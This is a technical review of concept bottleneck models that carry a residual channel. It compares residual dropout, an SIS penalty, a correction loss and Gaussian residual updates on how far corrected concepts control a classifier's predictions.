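*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces Concept Reasoning Models (CREAM). A frozen image network turns each picture into a list of features, and a learned linear layer splits these into one part for the concepts and another for the residual. An expert supplies a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class, and the network removes all other connections. The residual part is reduced to one number per class. The label predictor, usually a single linear layer, computes each class's score from the concepts permitted for that class and the class's residual number.

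Training uses the joint loss of Koh and colleagues, except that the whole residual is zero with probability p. The average task loss is then

(1 − p) · L_Y(with residual) + p · L_Y(without residual).

In the crow example, where r copies the predicted value of "black wing", the score with the residual fits the training data whenever a + b = 4, but the score without it fits only when a = 4. For any p above zero, only a = 4 and b = 0 minimise both terms, so a correction regains its full effect. Dropping residual units one at a time would work less well, because the remaining copies could replace the missing one.

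To choose p, the researchers measure concept channel importance (CCI). Let v(S) be the amount by which the model's loss falls when it can use the channels in S instead of always giving its average prediction. Then

φ_c = ½ [v(c) + v(c, r) − v(r)],

CCI = φ_c / v(c, r).

The first formula averages what the concepts contribute on their own and what they add once the residual is available. The researchers ask for a CCI above 0.5, so that the concepts matter more than the residual, but this threshold is low. A crow model with equal weights on the concept and its copy has a CCI of exactly 0.5, yet correcting the wing does not change its answer to yes.

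They also shuffle each channel across the test images and record how much accuracy falls. This test requires a higher p than CCI does. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, p had to reach about 0.75 with an incomplete concept set, or about 0.3 with a complete one, before shuffling the concepts reduced accuracy more than shuffling the residual did. The final models used p = 0.9 for the incomplete set and 0.8 for everything else, in each case the highest value tried.

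### Accuracy and concept importance in CREAM

The table shows average results over five training runs. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy from shuffling.

| Dataset | Black box | True concepts | CREAM | CREAM trained without a residual | CCI | Concepts shuffled | Residual shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7% | 60.0% | 92.4% | 57.1% | 0.80 | −59 points | −35 points |
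| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7% | 100% | 92.4% | 92.3% | 0.94 | −72 points | −3 points |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 74.9% | 100% | 72.9% | 71.1% | 0.96 | −72 points | −1 point |
| CelebA, 7 concepts | 78.1% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 0.98 | −30 points | 0 points |

The eight-concept clothing dataset is the only real test of the method, because on the other datasets the model does about as well without a residual. Its concepts are broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes", which do not separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, or sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, so the ten classes have only six distinct profiles and T is 60%. The 11-concept version adds three seasons, which separate the classes in each group.

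The eight-concept model's residual must sometimes override the concepts. With another picture's concepts, the model is about 33% accurate. If the residual only chose among classes with the same concepts, accuracy would be at most 22%, the chance that the two pictures share a concept profile. Swapping in another picture's residual does not reveal the override, because the model is then about 57% accurate, the same as a model trained without a residual, and we would expect that from such a residual too.

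The CCI of 0.80 is also reasonable for this dataset. The label carries 3.32 bits, and the concepts supply 2.37 of them. A residual that supplied exactly the missing 0.95 bits and was independent of the concepts would give a CCI between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on how much information it gave about the label by itself. The model could not have reached a CCI near 1 without losing accuracy.

Users can switch the residual off after training to get a decision based on the concepts alone. The paper doesn't report how accurate the trained models are with the residual off. Results from shuffling the residuals and from models trained without a residual suggest that accuracy would fall to about 57% on the eight-concept clothing data and drop by at most three points on the other datasets.

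Correcting CREAM's concepts improved its accuracy on all four datasets. On the eight-concept clothing data, an ordinary soft bottleneck's accuracy fell from 91% to about 60% as the researchers corrected its concepts, because the corrections erased leaked information. CREAM's accuracy rose because it keeps the information missing from the concepts in the residual, which corrections don't change.

On CUB, however, CREAM did not reach 100% accuracy even after the researchers had corrected every concept, although the true concepts identify the species. They suspect that the residual is the cause. Shuffling it lowers accuracy by only one point on average, but that average was measured in ordinary use, when the residual and the predicted concepts usually point to the same species. Correcting a concept puts the two in conflict, and the residual may determine the prediction in some of those cases.

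### Penalising the difference the residual makes

Debot and Marra penalise the model's reliance on the residual directly. They cannot train on SIS itself, the share of inputs on which the full model and its bottleneck mode agree, because agreement is all or nothing and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Their penalty, called SIS regularization, compares the predicted probabilities instead. Training maximises the sum over all examples of

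log p(y|c, x) + α log p(c|x) − β D(p, p̄).

Here p is the full model's distribution over labels and p̄ is the distribution in bottleneck mode. D measures how far apart they are, for instance by total variation distance or a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights α and β control the concept loss and the penalty, respectively. With β = 0 the model trains as usual, and as β grows the residual has less influence on the prediction.

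The penalty is stricter than the score because it compares probabilities. The crow model with weights of 1 on the concept and 3 on its copy has an SIS of 100%, since bottleneck mode always reaches the same answer as the full model. But the full model gives a correctly recognised crow a probability of 88% and bottleneck mode gives it 62%, so the penalty still pushes weight from the copy to the concept. Rescaling the residual doesn't avoid the penalty, because the penalty acts on predictions, not on the residual's size.

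Debot and Marra run bottleneck mode with the learned constant instead of the average residual when they train with the penalty, because this takes less computation and is easier to optimise.

Replacing the residual with something that isn't tied to the training-set average can also make bottleneck mode more capable. In the model whose residual selects a logic rule, averaging over the training set still applies one rule at a time, with uncertainty about which, and this is no more expressive than a linear layer. With the other kind of replacement, bottleneck mode can apply all the rules at once and output yes if any of them is satisfied.

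### What each method does to the same residual

The table compares residual dropout and the SIS penalty using the calculated weight on the residual in a linear label predictor. The predictor has one concept and one residual dimension, both averaging zero, and is fit by least squares. For the SIS penalty, D is the squared difference between the scores with and without the residual.

| What the residual holds | Neither method | Dropout, p = 0.8 | SIS penalty, β = 1 |
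|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the predicted concept | undetermined | 0 | 0 |
| A missing attribute, independent of the concept | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The label itself, when the concept alone is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Both methods remove the copy, however small p or β is. Dropout leaves the weight on missing information unchanged at any p below 1, because the residual still helps when it is present and a lower weight would not help when it is absent. But the SIS penalty divides that weight by 1 + β, whether or not the information is useful.

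In the last row, the concept has a larger weight than the residual under both methods (0.73 with dropout, 0.59 with the penalty). The predictor therefore follows the concept when the two disagree, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The residual's weight levels off at 0.36 as p approaches 1, whereas a large enough β can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

This fits an otherwise surprising result in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. On the eight-concept clothing data, CREAM stayed as accurate as the black box even with a residual dropout rate of 99%. Dropout trains the model to predict without the residual, but it doesn't limit how much the model uses the residual when it is available.

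A neural label predictor has even more freedom than a linear one because it can learn one rule for when the residual is all zeros and another for when it isn't. The second rule may ignore the concepts, so dropout guarantees only that the predictor has a concept-based rule, not that it uses that rule when the residual is nonzero.

### Results on CelebA and MNIST-Addition

Debot and Marra tested the penalty on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. For CelebA, they used the labels "male", "young" and "attractive" with an incomplete concept set. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are complete but too hard for their linear label predictors to combine. They stopped the task loss from reaching the concept predictor and trained the label predictor on predicted concepts, which creates an especially strong incentive to copy concepts into the residual. They tried 13 values of β from 0 to 5 with several layer sizes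 and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

They compared five kinds of model. Two have neural label predictors; one of these uses a plain vector as the residual, and the other is a concept embedding model. The other three have simpler label predictors that people can read: a linear layer, a logic rule that the residual builds for each image, and a logic rule that the residual selects from a learned list.

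Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values on both datasets, even the neural predictors on MNIST-Addition, which could have computed the sum from the digits without a residual. As in the crow example, the training loss did not favor the concepts over the residual. Once the researchers added the penalty, these models reached both high accuracy and high SIS, and in effect became strict bottlenecks.

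On MNIST-Addition, however, the readable predictors were either very accurate but wholly dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate, with little in between. No value of β can fix this, because the limitation is in the label predictor.

Better rules helped the rule-selecting model. With the rules from the decision tree, its SIS and accuracy were both almost perfect.

On CelebA the trade-off was more gradual. Every model lost some accuracy as its SIS rose, as expected when the residual holds information that the attributes lack, and β determined where each model fell on the trade-off curve.

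The researchers also compared the penalty with two existing ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts, both applied to the neural model with a vector residual on CelebA. One was residual dropout in the style of CREAM. It raised SIS only as far as was possible without losing accuracy, which is what the calculation above predicts for missing information. The other, gradient detaching, adds a concept score and a residual score:

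ŷ = f(c) + g(r).

It trains f to predict the label from the concepts alone and uses a separate loss to train the residual part. (The paper prints the same loss for both steps, but the second presumably uses the sum.) This raised SIS only slightly. Training f alone makes the concept score as good as possible, but nothing limits the size of g, so the residual can still outweigh the concept score.

Part of the penalised models' advantage over the dropout models may come from the measurement, because only the penalised models had a learned replacement for the residual. Dropout replaced the residual with zero during training, but the researchers measured the dropout models with the average residual. Measuring each model with the replacement used in its training would be a fairer comparison.

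Correcting concepts raised accuracy more in models trained with the penalty than in those trained without it. For each kind of model, the researchers took the settings that were most accurate without the penalty, retrained with various values of β, and corrected concepts in random order. Based on the calculation, corrections may help more because the label predictor has to put more weight on the named values when it puts less on copies.

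A stronger response to corrections can have other causes. Huang and colleagues considered whether a larger bottleneck could explain why their integrity-trained model gained more from corrections than a concept embedding model. They argue that the model's larger drop in performance when given wrong concept values suggests that it bypasses the concepts less. But a model that puts larger weights on its concepts would show the same pattern.

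### Reading the linear predictor for "Young"

Debot and Marra compared the most accurate linear models trained on CelebA with and without the penalty to see whether the penalty makes a linear label predictor easier to read. The model trained with the penalty had an accuracy of 84.75%, and the one trained without it had an accuracy of 84.94%.

For the label "Young", many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to residual dimensions, such as number 11, that a reader cannot interpret. In the penalised model, the largest weights belonged to named attributes such as grey hair, and total weight had shifted from the residual to the concepts. The researchers had selected this model for its accuracy, not its SIS, so even a setting that lost almost no accuracy made the predictor much easier to interpret.

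Weights are only a rough guide to how much the predictor uses each input, though. A residual dimension with values in the hundreds can dominate a decision even with a tiny weight, while a concept that is only 0 or 1 needs a large one. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input gives a better comparison. The example also covers only one label on one dataset, so the small loss of accuracy for "Young" may not hold where the concepts are much less complete.

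### When the methods fail

If the concept set is badly incomplete, a large β removes information the model needs. On the animal data with nine concepts, forcing the two modes to agree everywhere would lower accuracy to that of the strict bottleneck, 24 points below the black box. Dropout avoids this loss while the residual is on, but accuracy falls by the same amount when a user switches it off.

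With either method, a jointly trained model that can't rely on the residual may instead learn to encode the missing information in its soft concept values. SIS can't detect this, because bottleneck mode uses the same concept values as the full model.

CREAM uses its expert graph to prevent such leakage. In a test without a residual on the eight-concept clothing data, accuracy was 57% when each class could use only its permitted concepts. Removing that restriction raised accuracy to 68%, or to 90% when the model also stopped treating the concepts as mutually exclusive. The true concepts support only 60% accuracy, so the excess came from leakage. Debot and Marra's hard concept values and blocked gradient need no graph and are probably simpler for most designers.

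A graph can also be wrong. CREAM's graph for CUB was based on the assumption that all colours are related, as are all patterns and all shapes. Its concept accuracy was 87%, compared with 95% for the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues. Giving the concepts more weight is less useful if they are less accurate.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Choosing β should start with the reference scores. If B − S is close to zero, an SIS near 100% is a reasonable target. On the nine-concept animals, any target above about 76% lowers accuracy below the black box's.

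The next step is to train the model with several values of β, including zero, and plot accuracy against SIS on validation data. Using several random seeds is worthwhile because a setting can look good by luck, especially when only the best points are kept. If the models fall into two clusters with nothing between them, as the readable predictors did on MNIST-Addition, replacing the label predictor is better than continuing to adjust β.

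The best point depends on who uses the model. On 1,000 photographs, raising SIS from 80% to 90% makes 100 fewer decisions depend on the residual, and losing one percentage point of accuracy adds ten mistakes. For a model that runs unattended, the extra mistakes probably matter more. If a birdwatcher checks each case, accuracy after a realistic number of corrections is the better criterion, so the choice between models with similar SIS values should depend on their intervention curves.

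The same model can also run in both modes for every photograph. When the two predictions agree, the birdwatcher knows that the named attributes alone lead to the same species. Someone can examine the photograph more closely if the predictions differ. The bottleneck mode must be reasonably accurate for this to work, and residual dropout can make it so even if it does little to raise SIS.

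## Training on corrected concepts

Residual dropout and the SIS penalty train a model to work without its residual. But when a birdwatcher corrects a wing concept, the residual stays in place, so designers can also train for that situation directly. The correction loss, L_int, is the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. It penalises a residual that overrides correct concepts but doesn't limit what the residual contains.

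### The correction loss

For a model with a residual, the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes becomes

L_int = E[L_Y(f(c, r(x)), y)],

where c holds the true concept values and E is the average over training examples. Training minimises the usual joint loss plus λ_int · L_int. The extra term needs only one more pass through the label predictor. In a concept embedding model it lengthened training by about 10%.

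When each concept is a single number, the true value replaces the prediction entirely. L_int then trains the label predictor and the residual, and it can affect the concept predictor only through layers that the concept predictor shares with the residual.

In the crow example, where r copies the predicted value of "black wing", the ordinary task loss accepts any split of the weight between a on the concept and b on the copy. Suppose again that half the photographs show crows, and that the concept predictor is wrong for a share e of the crows and of the other birds. With a + b held at 4 and a squared error around the targets +2 and −2, the correction loss is

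L_int = e(4 − a)².

Only birds with a wrong concept prediction contribute to this loss. The loss is zero only when a = 4, which is also the weight that training on true concepts gives.

However, this preference is weak when the concept predictor is nearly perfect on the training photographs, because the factor e is then small. The table lists the weights that minimise the sum of the loss and a weight decay term, 0.001(a² + b²), which favours an even split.

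| Training photographs with a wrong concept | λ_int | Weight on the concept | Weight on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

A network that has almost memorised its training set therefore needs a large λ_int. This may be one reason why Espinosa Zarlenga chose 5 or 10 for the incomplete bird data. The candidates were 0, 1, 5 and 10, compared by the area under the intervention curve on validation data.

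### Random corrections and independent training

Concept embedding models already used a similar method, RandInt, in 2022. During training, each concept takes its true value with probability p, usually 0.25. With a single concept, the average task loss is (1 − p) times the ordinary loss plus p times L_int, so p = 0.25 has the same effect as λ_int = 1/3.

The two methods differ more when there are many concepts. If RandInt corrects each of 22 concepts independently, it corrects five or six on average, and the chance of correcting all 22 is about 6 in 100 trillion. Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an approximation to L_int, but RandInt mostly trains the model with only some concepts corrected, whereas L_int always trains it with all of them corrected. RandInt also reduced the accuracy of hybrid models in the 2022 experiments, while L_int did not in his.

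As λ_int grows without bound, training approaches independent training, in which the label predictor learns only from true concepts. In a model with a residual, this limit is essentially the semi-independent training that Zabounidis and colleagues used. On CUB, their plain residual model responded to corrections but lost little accuracy when it received another bird's concepts. The residual had learned to identify the species largely by itself, even though the label predictor was trained with true concepts throughout.

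This can happen because the residual's mistakes appear mainly on new photographs, too late to influence training.

### The argument that some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga presents L_int in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He argues that a model with an incomplete concept set can be accurate only if information about the label reaches the label predictor by some other route. Much of the literature treats leakage as a defect to remove.

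He calls leakage benign when it meets his two conditions, sufficiency and localisation, meaning that the residual supplies the label information the concepts lack without making any concept redundant. The definition also covers designs without a separate residual, as long as each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction changes and a part that it leaves unchanged.

He proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency. Once every concept is correct, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains, which is

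H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising I(Y;R|C), the information about the label that the residual adds to the true concepts. This information cannot exceed I(Y;X|C), because the network computes the residual from the input. In the CIFAR-100 example, a superclass leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the class. The loss falls to 1.32 bits if the residual supplies one bit, and to zero if it supplies all 2.32. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that a correction changes only the concept part.

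But sufficiency doesn't ensure that the concepts control the decision. Model A's residual specifies one of the five classes within the superclass, while model B's residual identifies the class outright. Both models have an L_int of zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish them, but localisation does. The superclass adds 4.32 bits of information about the class when model A's residual is known, as much as the true superclass provides on its own, and none when model B's residual is known.

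Localisation is hard to train for directly because it involves mutual information between large vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga instead expects it to emerge from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions before complicated ones. A label predictor that receives the corrected value needs the residual only for information missing from that value. A network that predicts the concept, encodes the same information again elsewhere and still supplies the missing information seems more complicated.

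This is plausible but does not hold for every task. To output "the third of the five classes", model A's residual network must usually have recognised the class already, so naming the class outright would be no harder. On CIFAR-100, the plain residual of Zabounidis and colleagues came close to naming the class outright, since their model hardly needed the right superclass.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the hypothesis on an ordinary network with no concept loss. He chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and applied L_int as if each neuron stood for one of the bird concepts. The network became responsive to corrections, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%. The corrected examples presumably taught the label predictor what each neuron should mean, and the ordinary task loss then pulled the neurons towards those meanings. The experiment makes it credible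 that L_int encourages localisation, although the AUC is well below what direct concept labels achieve.

He also acknowledges that no property of the representations can guarantee effective corrections, because the label predictor may not depend on the corrected concepts. A hybrid model can separate its concepts cleanly from its residual and still make the same predictions whatever concepts a user changes.

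### The test with 500 residual dimensions

His main test uses the 22-concept bird data and a hybrid with a linear label predictor and 500 residual dimensions, about 23 for each concept. This hybrid responds to corrections only when training includes L_int. With λ_int = 5, the area under its intervention curve is well above that of an independently trained bottleneck.

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with L_int |
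|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

He also compared the label predictors by listing, for each species, the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in the hybrid and the five in the independent bottleneck. On average, the two lists had 4.31 units in common. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent bottleneck. Five units drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would have about 0.05 in common with the independent bottleneck's list.

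After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with all 22 concepts correct. It must therefore have combined the corrected values with information from its residual, as intended.

L_int also made hybrids and concept embedding models responsive on the 312-attribute version of CUB, on CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts, and on the nine-concept animal data. It did the same on SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 examples of each. A residual can easily memorise so few examples, so Espinosa Zarlenga also tested versions that dropped 75% of the residual units during training.

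L_int worked less well in a model without a separate residual. On the animal data with nine concepts, a joint bottleneck with soft concept values was more accurate than an independent one before corrections, but its accuracy fell as corrections began. Information missing from the concepts had leaked into the soft values, and the corrections overwrote it. L_int can't prevent this, because after a full correction the model has only the true concepts to predict from.

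When he used all 112 bird attributes, the same kinds of model responded to corrections even without L_int, though some only slightly. Using all the attributes made the concept list complete, but it also reduced the 500-dimension hybrid's residual dimensions per concept from 23 to 4.5. The 2022 hybrids that barely responded to corrections used the same 112 attributes but had 15 residual dimensions per concept. The ratio of residual dimensions to concepts may therefore matter in addition to completeness, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

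### Whether the hybrid's decisions rest on its concepts

The weight comparison covers only the five largest weights, and many small weights can together affect the score more than those five. Suppose that five named concepts each hold for half the birds and have a weight of 1, while 500 residual dimensions each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1. The five largest weights then all belong to concepts. But if all the concepts and dimensions are independent, the concepts' contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 1.12, and the residual's has one of 2.24, twice as large.

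The residual also appears to repeat some of the information in the concepts. A linear label predictor identifies 84.91% of the birds from the true values of all 22 concepts, while the independent bottleneck identifies 47.61% from predicted values. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the predicted concepts point to the right profile for roughly 56% of the photographs. If the residual only distinguished species that share a profile, the hybrid could not score much beyond 56%, but it scores 73.31%. The residual must therefore make up for a wrong concept prediction in many cases.

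This overlap is useful before anyone makes a correction, and L_int trains the label predictor to rely on the concept value when it disagrees with the residual. But the overlap also means that the residual in this supposedly benign model contains more than the information missing from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report estimates of sufficiency or localisation for the trained hybrid, so it is unclear whether the model meets his own conditions.

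SIS would measure how many decisions change without the residual, but there seems to be no published SIS for a model trained with L_int. If the hybrid in bottleneck mode is no more accurate than the independent bottleneck, the accuracies imply that its two modes disagree on at least 25.7% of photographs. Its SIS would then be at most 74.3% and could be far lower.

In the closest measurement, Debot and Marra trained concept embedding models with random corrections at p = 0.05 and report low SIS values for models trained without their penalty. This is weak evidence about L_int, because a 5% correction rate gives little incentive to use the concepts. They also note that the response to corrections depends on the architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those seen in training, as well as on how much the model relies on its concepts.

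The disagreement over benign leakage is partly about what interpretability means. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics rarely define it, which makes their claims impossible to refute, so he uses common substitutes such as concept AUC, intervention curves and weights. His hybrid does well on those measures. Debot and Marra, however, define a prediction as interpretable only if it comes entirely from units that people can interpret, which SIS tests. By that definition, at least a quarter of the hybrid's decisions are probably not interpretable.

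He reasonably answers that when the concept list is incomplete, even a strict bottleneck can only partly explain the label, and it is much less accurate than the hybrid. A user who wants to benefit from corrections would probably choose the hybrid. Someone who must justify each decision from the listed attributes has reason to choose the strict bottleneck, or at least to check when the hybrid's two modes disagree.

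*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to reduce leakage by adding penalties that restrict the information in the concept units. It reports that accuracy then rises each time another attribute group is corrected. The paper takes this steady rise as a sign of little leakage, but accuracy also rises with corrections in the hybrid model, which has 500 unlabelled dimensions.

### Partly corrected concepts

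L_int covers only the state in which every concept is correct. A birdwatcher will more often correct two or three attributes and stop.

Suppose the crow model has two concepts, "black wing" and "black back", whose true values always agree. Glare affects the whole bird, so the predicted values agree too. The ordinary task loss and L_int then depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 5 on the wing and −1 on the back give the same loss as 2 and 2. If both concepts are mispredicted for a crow, correcting both raises the score from −2 to +2, but with weights of 5 and −1, correcting the back alone lowers it to −3.

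*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, adds a monotonic loss to prevent this. During training, the method draws a random set S of concepts to correct and one further concept i. The loss is

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S))],

where ℓ is the task loss after those corrections. It is positive only when the additional correction makes the prediction worse. In the example it rules out the negative weight but accepts any split without one, including 4 and 0. The gradient doesn't pass through the predicted concepts, so the model can't lower this loss by making its concept predictions worse.

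The researchers tested the training losses L_int and L_mono on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, drawn from the 312 attributes labelled for each photograph. For each model, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either training loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them lowered the average task loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state worse than the starting point. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections differed by at most 0.3 points among the three kinds of training. Concept predictions were slightly worse with both losses than with neither, with a mean squared error of 0.1461 compared with 0.1410.

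The 91.2% counts any rise in the loss, however small, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. With L_int alone, the largest rise averaged 0.0054. If the task loss is cross-entropy, a rise of that size typically lowers the probability of the correct species by about half a percent. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction may harm the prediction for a single photograph much more.

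The gain from L_int was also tiny, with 50 corrections lowering the loss by only 0.0019. Noisy labels are a likely explanation, since the label predictor is unlikely to learn to rely on "true" values that are often wrong. Corrections help far more in the 22-concept experiments, which use class-level labels.

The paper's proof that corrections can do unlimited damage under near-perfect sufficiency is less of a problem for L_int itself. In the glare example, the residual recorded whether wing and bill matched, so correcting the wing produced an error about the bill. L_int includes that error in the training loss, so it would push the residual towards recording the bill colour directly, provided the concept predictor makes such mistakes during training.

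### Letting a correction update the residual

Marcou and colleagues address the fixed residual more directly with their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-SCBM), in which correcting a concept also changes the residual. It extends a 2024 model that used the same technique to pass a correction from one named concept to others.

For each photograph, the network predicts the means and covariance matrix Σ of a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept logits z_c and the residual logits z_r. The model samples logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, and then draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and each residual unit. A linear predictor computes the label from these values.

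When someone corrects concepts, the model computes what the residual should be, given the corrected logits. Its new mean and covariance are

mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr.

Suppose that the logits for "black wing" and one residual unit each have a mean of −2 and a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. The birdwatcher confirms a black wing, and the model converts this answer to a logit of 3, which is 5 above the original mean. The residual's mean logit rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4, from −2 to 2, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At the mean logit, the probability that the residual unit equals 1 rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

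In a crow model with a weight of 1 on the concept and 3 on this unit, the expected score after the correction is about 1 + 3 × 0.88 − 2 = 1.64, so the correction succeeds even though most of the weight is on the copy. If the residual were left at 0.12, the score would be −0.64 and the answer would still be no. With a covariance of only 0.2, the residual's mean would rise to −1 and the score to about −0.19, so the answer would also stay no.

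Training also includes a version of L_int, which is the task loss computed after setting all concepts to their true values and updating the residual with the formula above. The table shows accuracy before corrections, and each model with a residual has 20 residual units.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Gaussian without a residual | 49.03% | 68.43% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.77% | 91.87% |
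| Res-SCBM without L_int | 64.43% | 91.87% |
| Res-SCBM with L_int | 68.20% | 91.77% |

The residual accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets. L_int adds nearly four points on the birds and nothing on the animals. On the birds, full correction brings Res-SCBM's accuracy above 90%. Res-SCBM is also more accurate there than the concept embedding model after only a few corrections, when an advantage is most useful, but the concept embedding model matches it with more corrections.

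With the complete concept lists, the residual made little difference. Even after the researchers had corrected all 85 concepts in the animal dataset, Res-SCBM was less accurate than a linear classifier given the true concepts, so its residual may still have interfered with some decisions.

### Residual size with and without the correction loss

Marcou and colleagues also trained Res-SCBMs with 500 residual units on the bird dataset with 22 concepts, with and without L_int. Few other experiments vary the residual's size while keeping the rest of the design the same.

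| Residual units | Without L_int | With L_int |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Accuracy rises with corrections | Rises more strongly |
| 500 | Accuracy hardly changes | Rises about as strongly as with 20 units |

Concept AUC followed similar curves in all four models, so the difference must come from how the label predictor uses the corrected values. The size effect agrees with the crow calculation, in which adding copies reduces the weight on the concept.

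The 500-unit model without L_int could use the Gaussian update to adjust its residual after every correction, yet its accuracy barely changed. The update was evidently not enough to keep the concepts in control without L_int.

The likely reason, according to the researchers, is that the covariance in the formula describes uncertainty within a single photograph. The predicted means of a concept and a residual unit may rise and fall together across photographs while their covariance within each photograph is close to zero. The residual can then be a nearly perfect copy of the concept, yet correcting the concept doesn't change it. Training also penalizes the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which discourages links between variables unless they reduce the other losses.

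The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts, the network has to predict 903 distinct entries for every photograph if there are 20 residual units, and 136,503 if there are 500.

It is still unclear how much the update contributes when L_int is present, because the published comparison has no model with an ordinary fixed residual of 20 units trained with L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500-dimension hybrid had such a fixed residual and reached 73.31% on the same 22 concepts, five points more than Res-SCBM, though with different training settings. It therefore makes sense to try a small fixed residual with L_int first, and to add the Gaussian update only if it improves the first few steps of the intervention curve.

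## Adding a residual to a frozen, already trained model

Most of the models described so far need a new training run with concept labels for every training example. Someone who already has an accurate network may prefer to keep it and add named concepts afterwards. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) freezes the network and trains small linear models on its output to produce a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM). A hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a residual after the concept part is finished, so the residual can't shrink the concept weights, though it can still outweigh them.

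### Finding concepts in a frozen network

The frozen network, called the backbone, turns a photograph x into an embedding f(x), a list of numbers. Each concept needs a direction in embedding space. One way to find it is to train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of 50 images with the concept from those of 50 images without it. The concept direction v_i is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the task's own training photographs with concepts.

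A second way is to use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It maps images and text into the same space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took suitable words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as cats having whiskers. CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts like the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanomas.

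The value of concept i is the projection of the embedding onto its direction,

⟨f(x), v_i⟩ / ‖v_i‖².

Each concept value is a real number with no fixed range, so correcting it requires converting a person's yes or no into a suitable number, as with logits. A linear label predictor g then computes the class scores from the concept values. Its training loss includes a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, which leaves fewer weights to read. For the class "rose", the largest weights belong to flower, thorns and red.

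### Fitting the residual to what remains

PCBM-h freezes the concept directions and g, then trains a second predictor r on the raw embedding by minimising

L_Y(g(concept values) + r(f(x)), y).

The residual predictor is also linear, with a small penalty on its squared weights, and the model adds the two scores for each class.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets. The CIFAR and CUB rows below give accuracy. In COCO-Stuff, the model looks for 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes. Its row gives mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above images that don't. The rows for HAM10000 and ISIC, which contain photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, give the AUC. All values are multiplied by 100.

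| Dataset and concepts | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 170 labelled concepts | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 206 text concepts | 88.8 | 83.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 170 labelled concepts | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 527 text concepts | 70.1 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| COCO-Stuff, labelled concepts | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| COCO-Stuff, 822 text concepts | 77.0 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
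| CUB, 112 labelled concepts | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000, 8 labelled concepts | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC, 8 labelled concepts | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

Without a residual, the PCBM scores 11 points below the original model on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 below it on ISIC, so the paper is generous in describing the two as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100. The residual's gain on ISIC is uncertain because the score with the residual, 80.1, has a standard error of 5.6.

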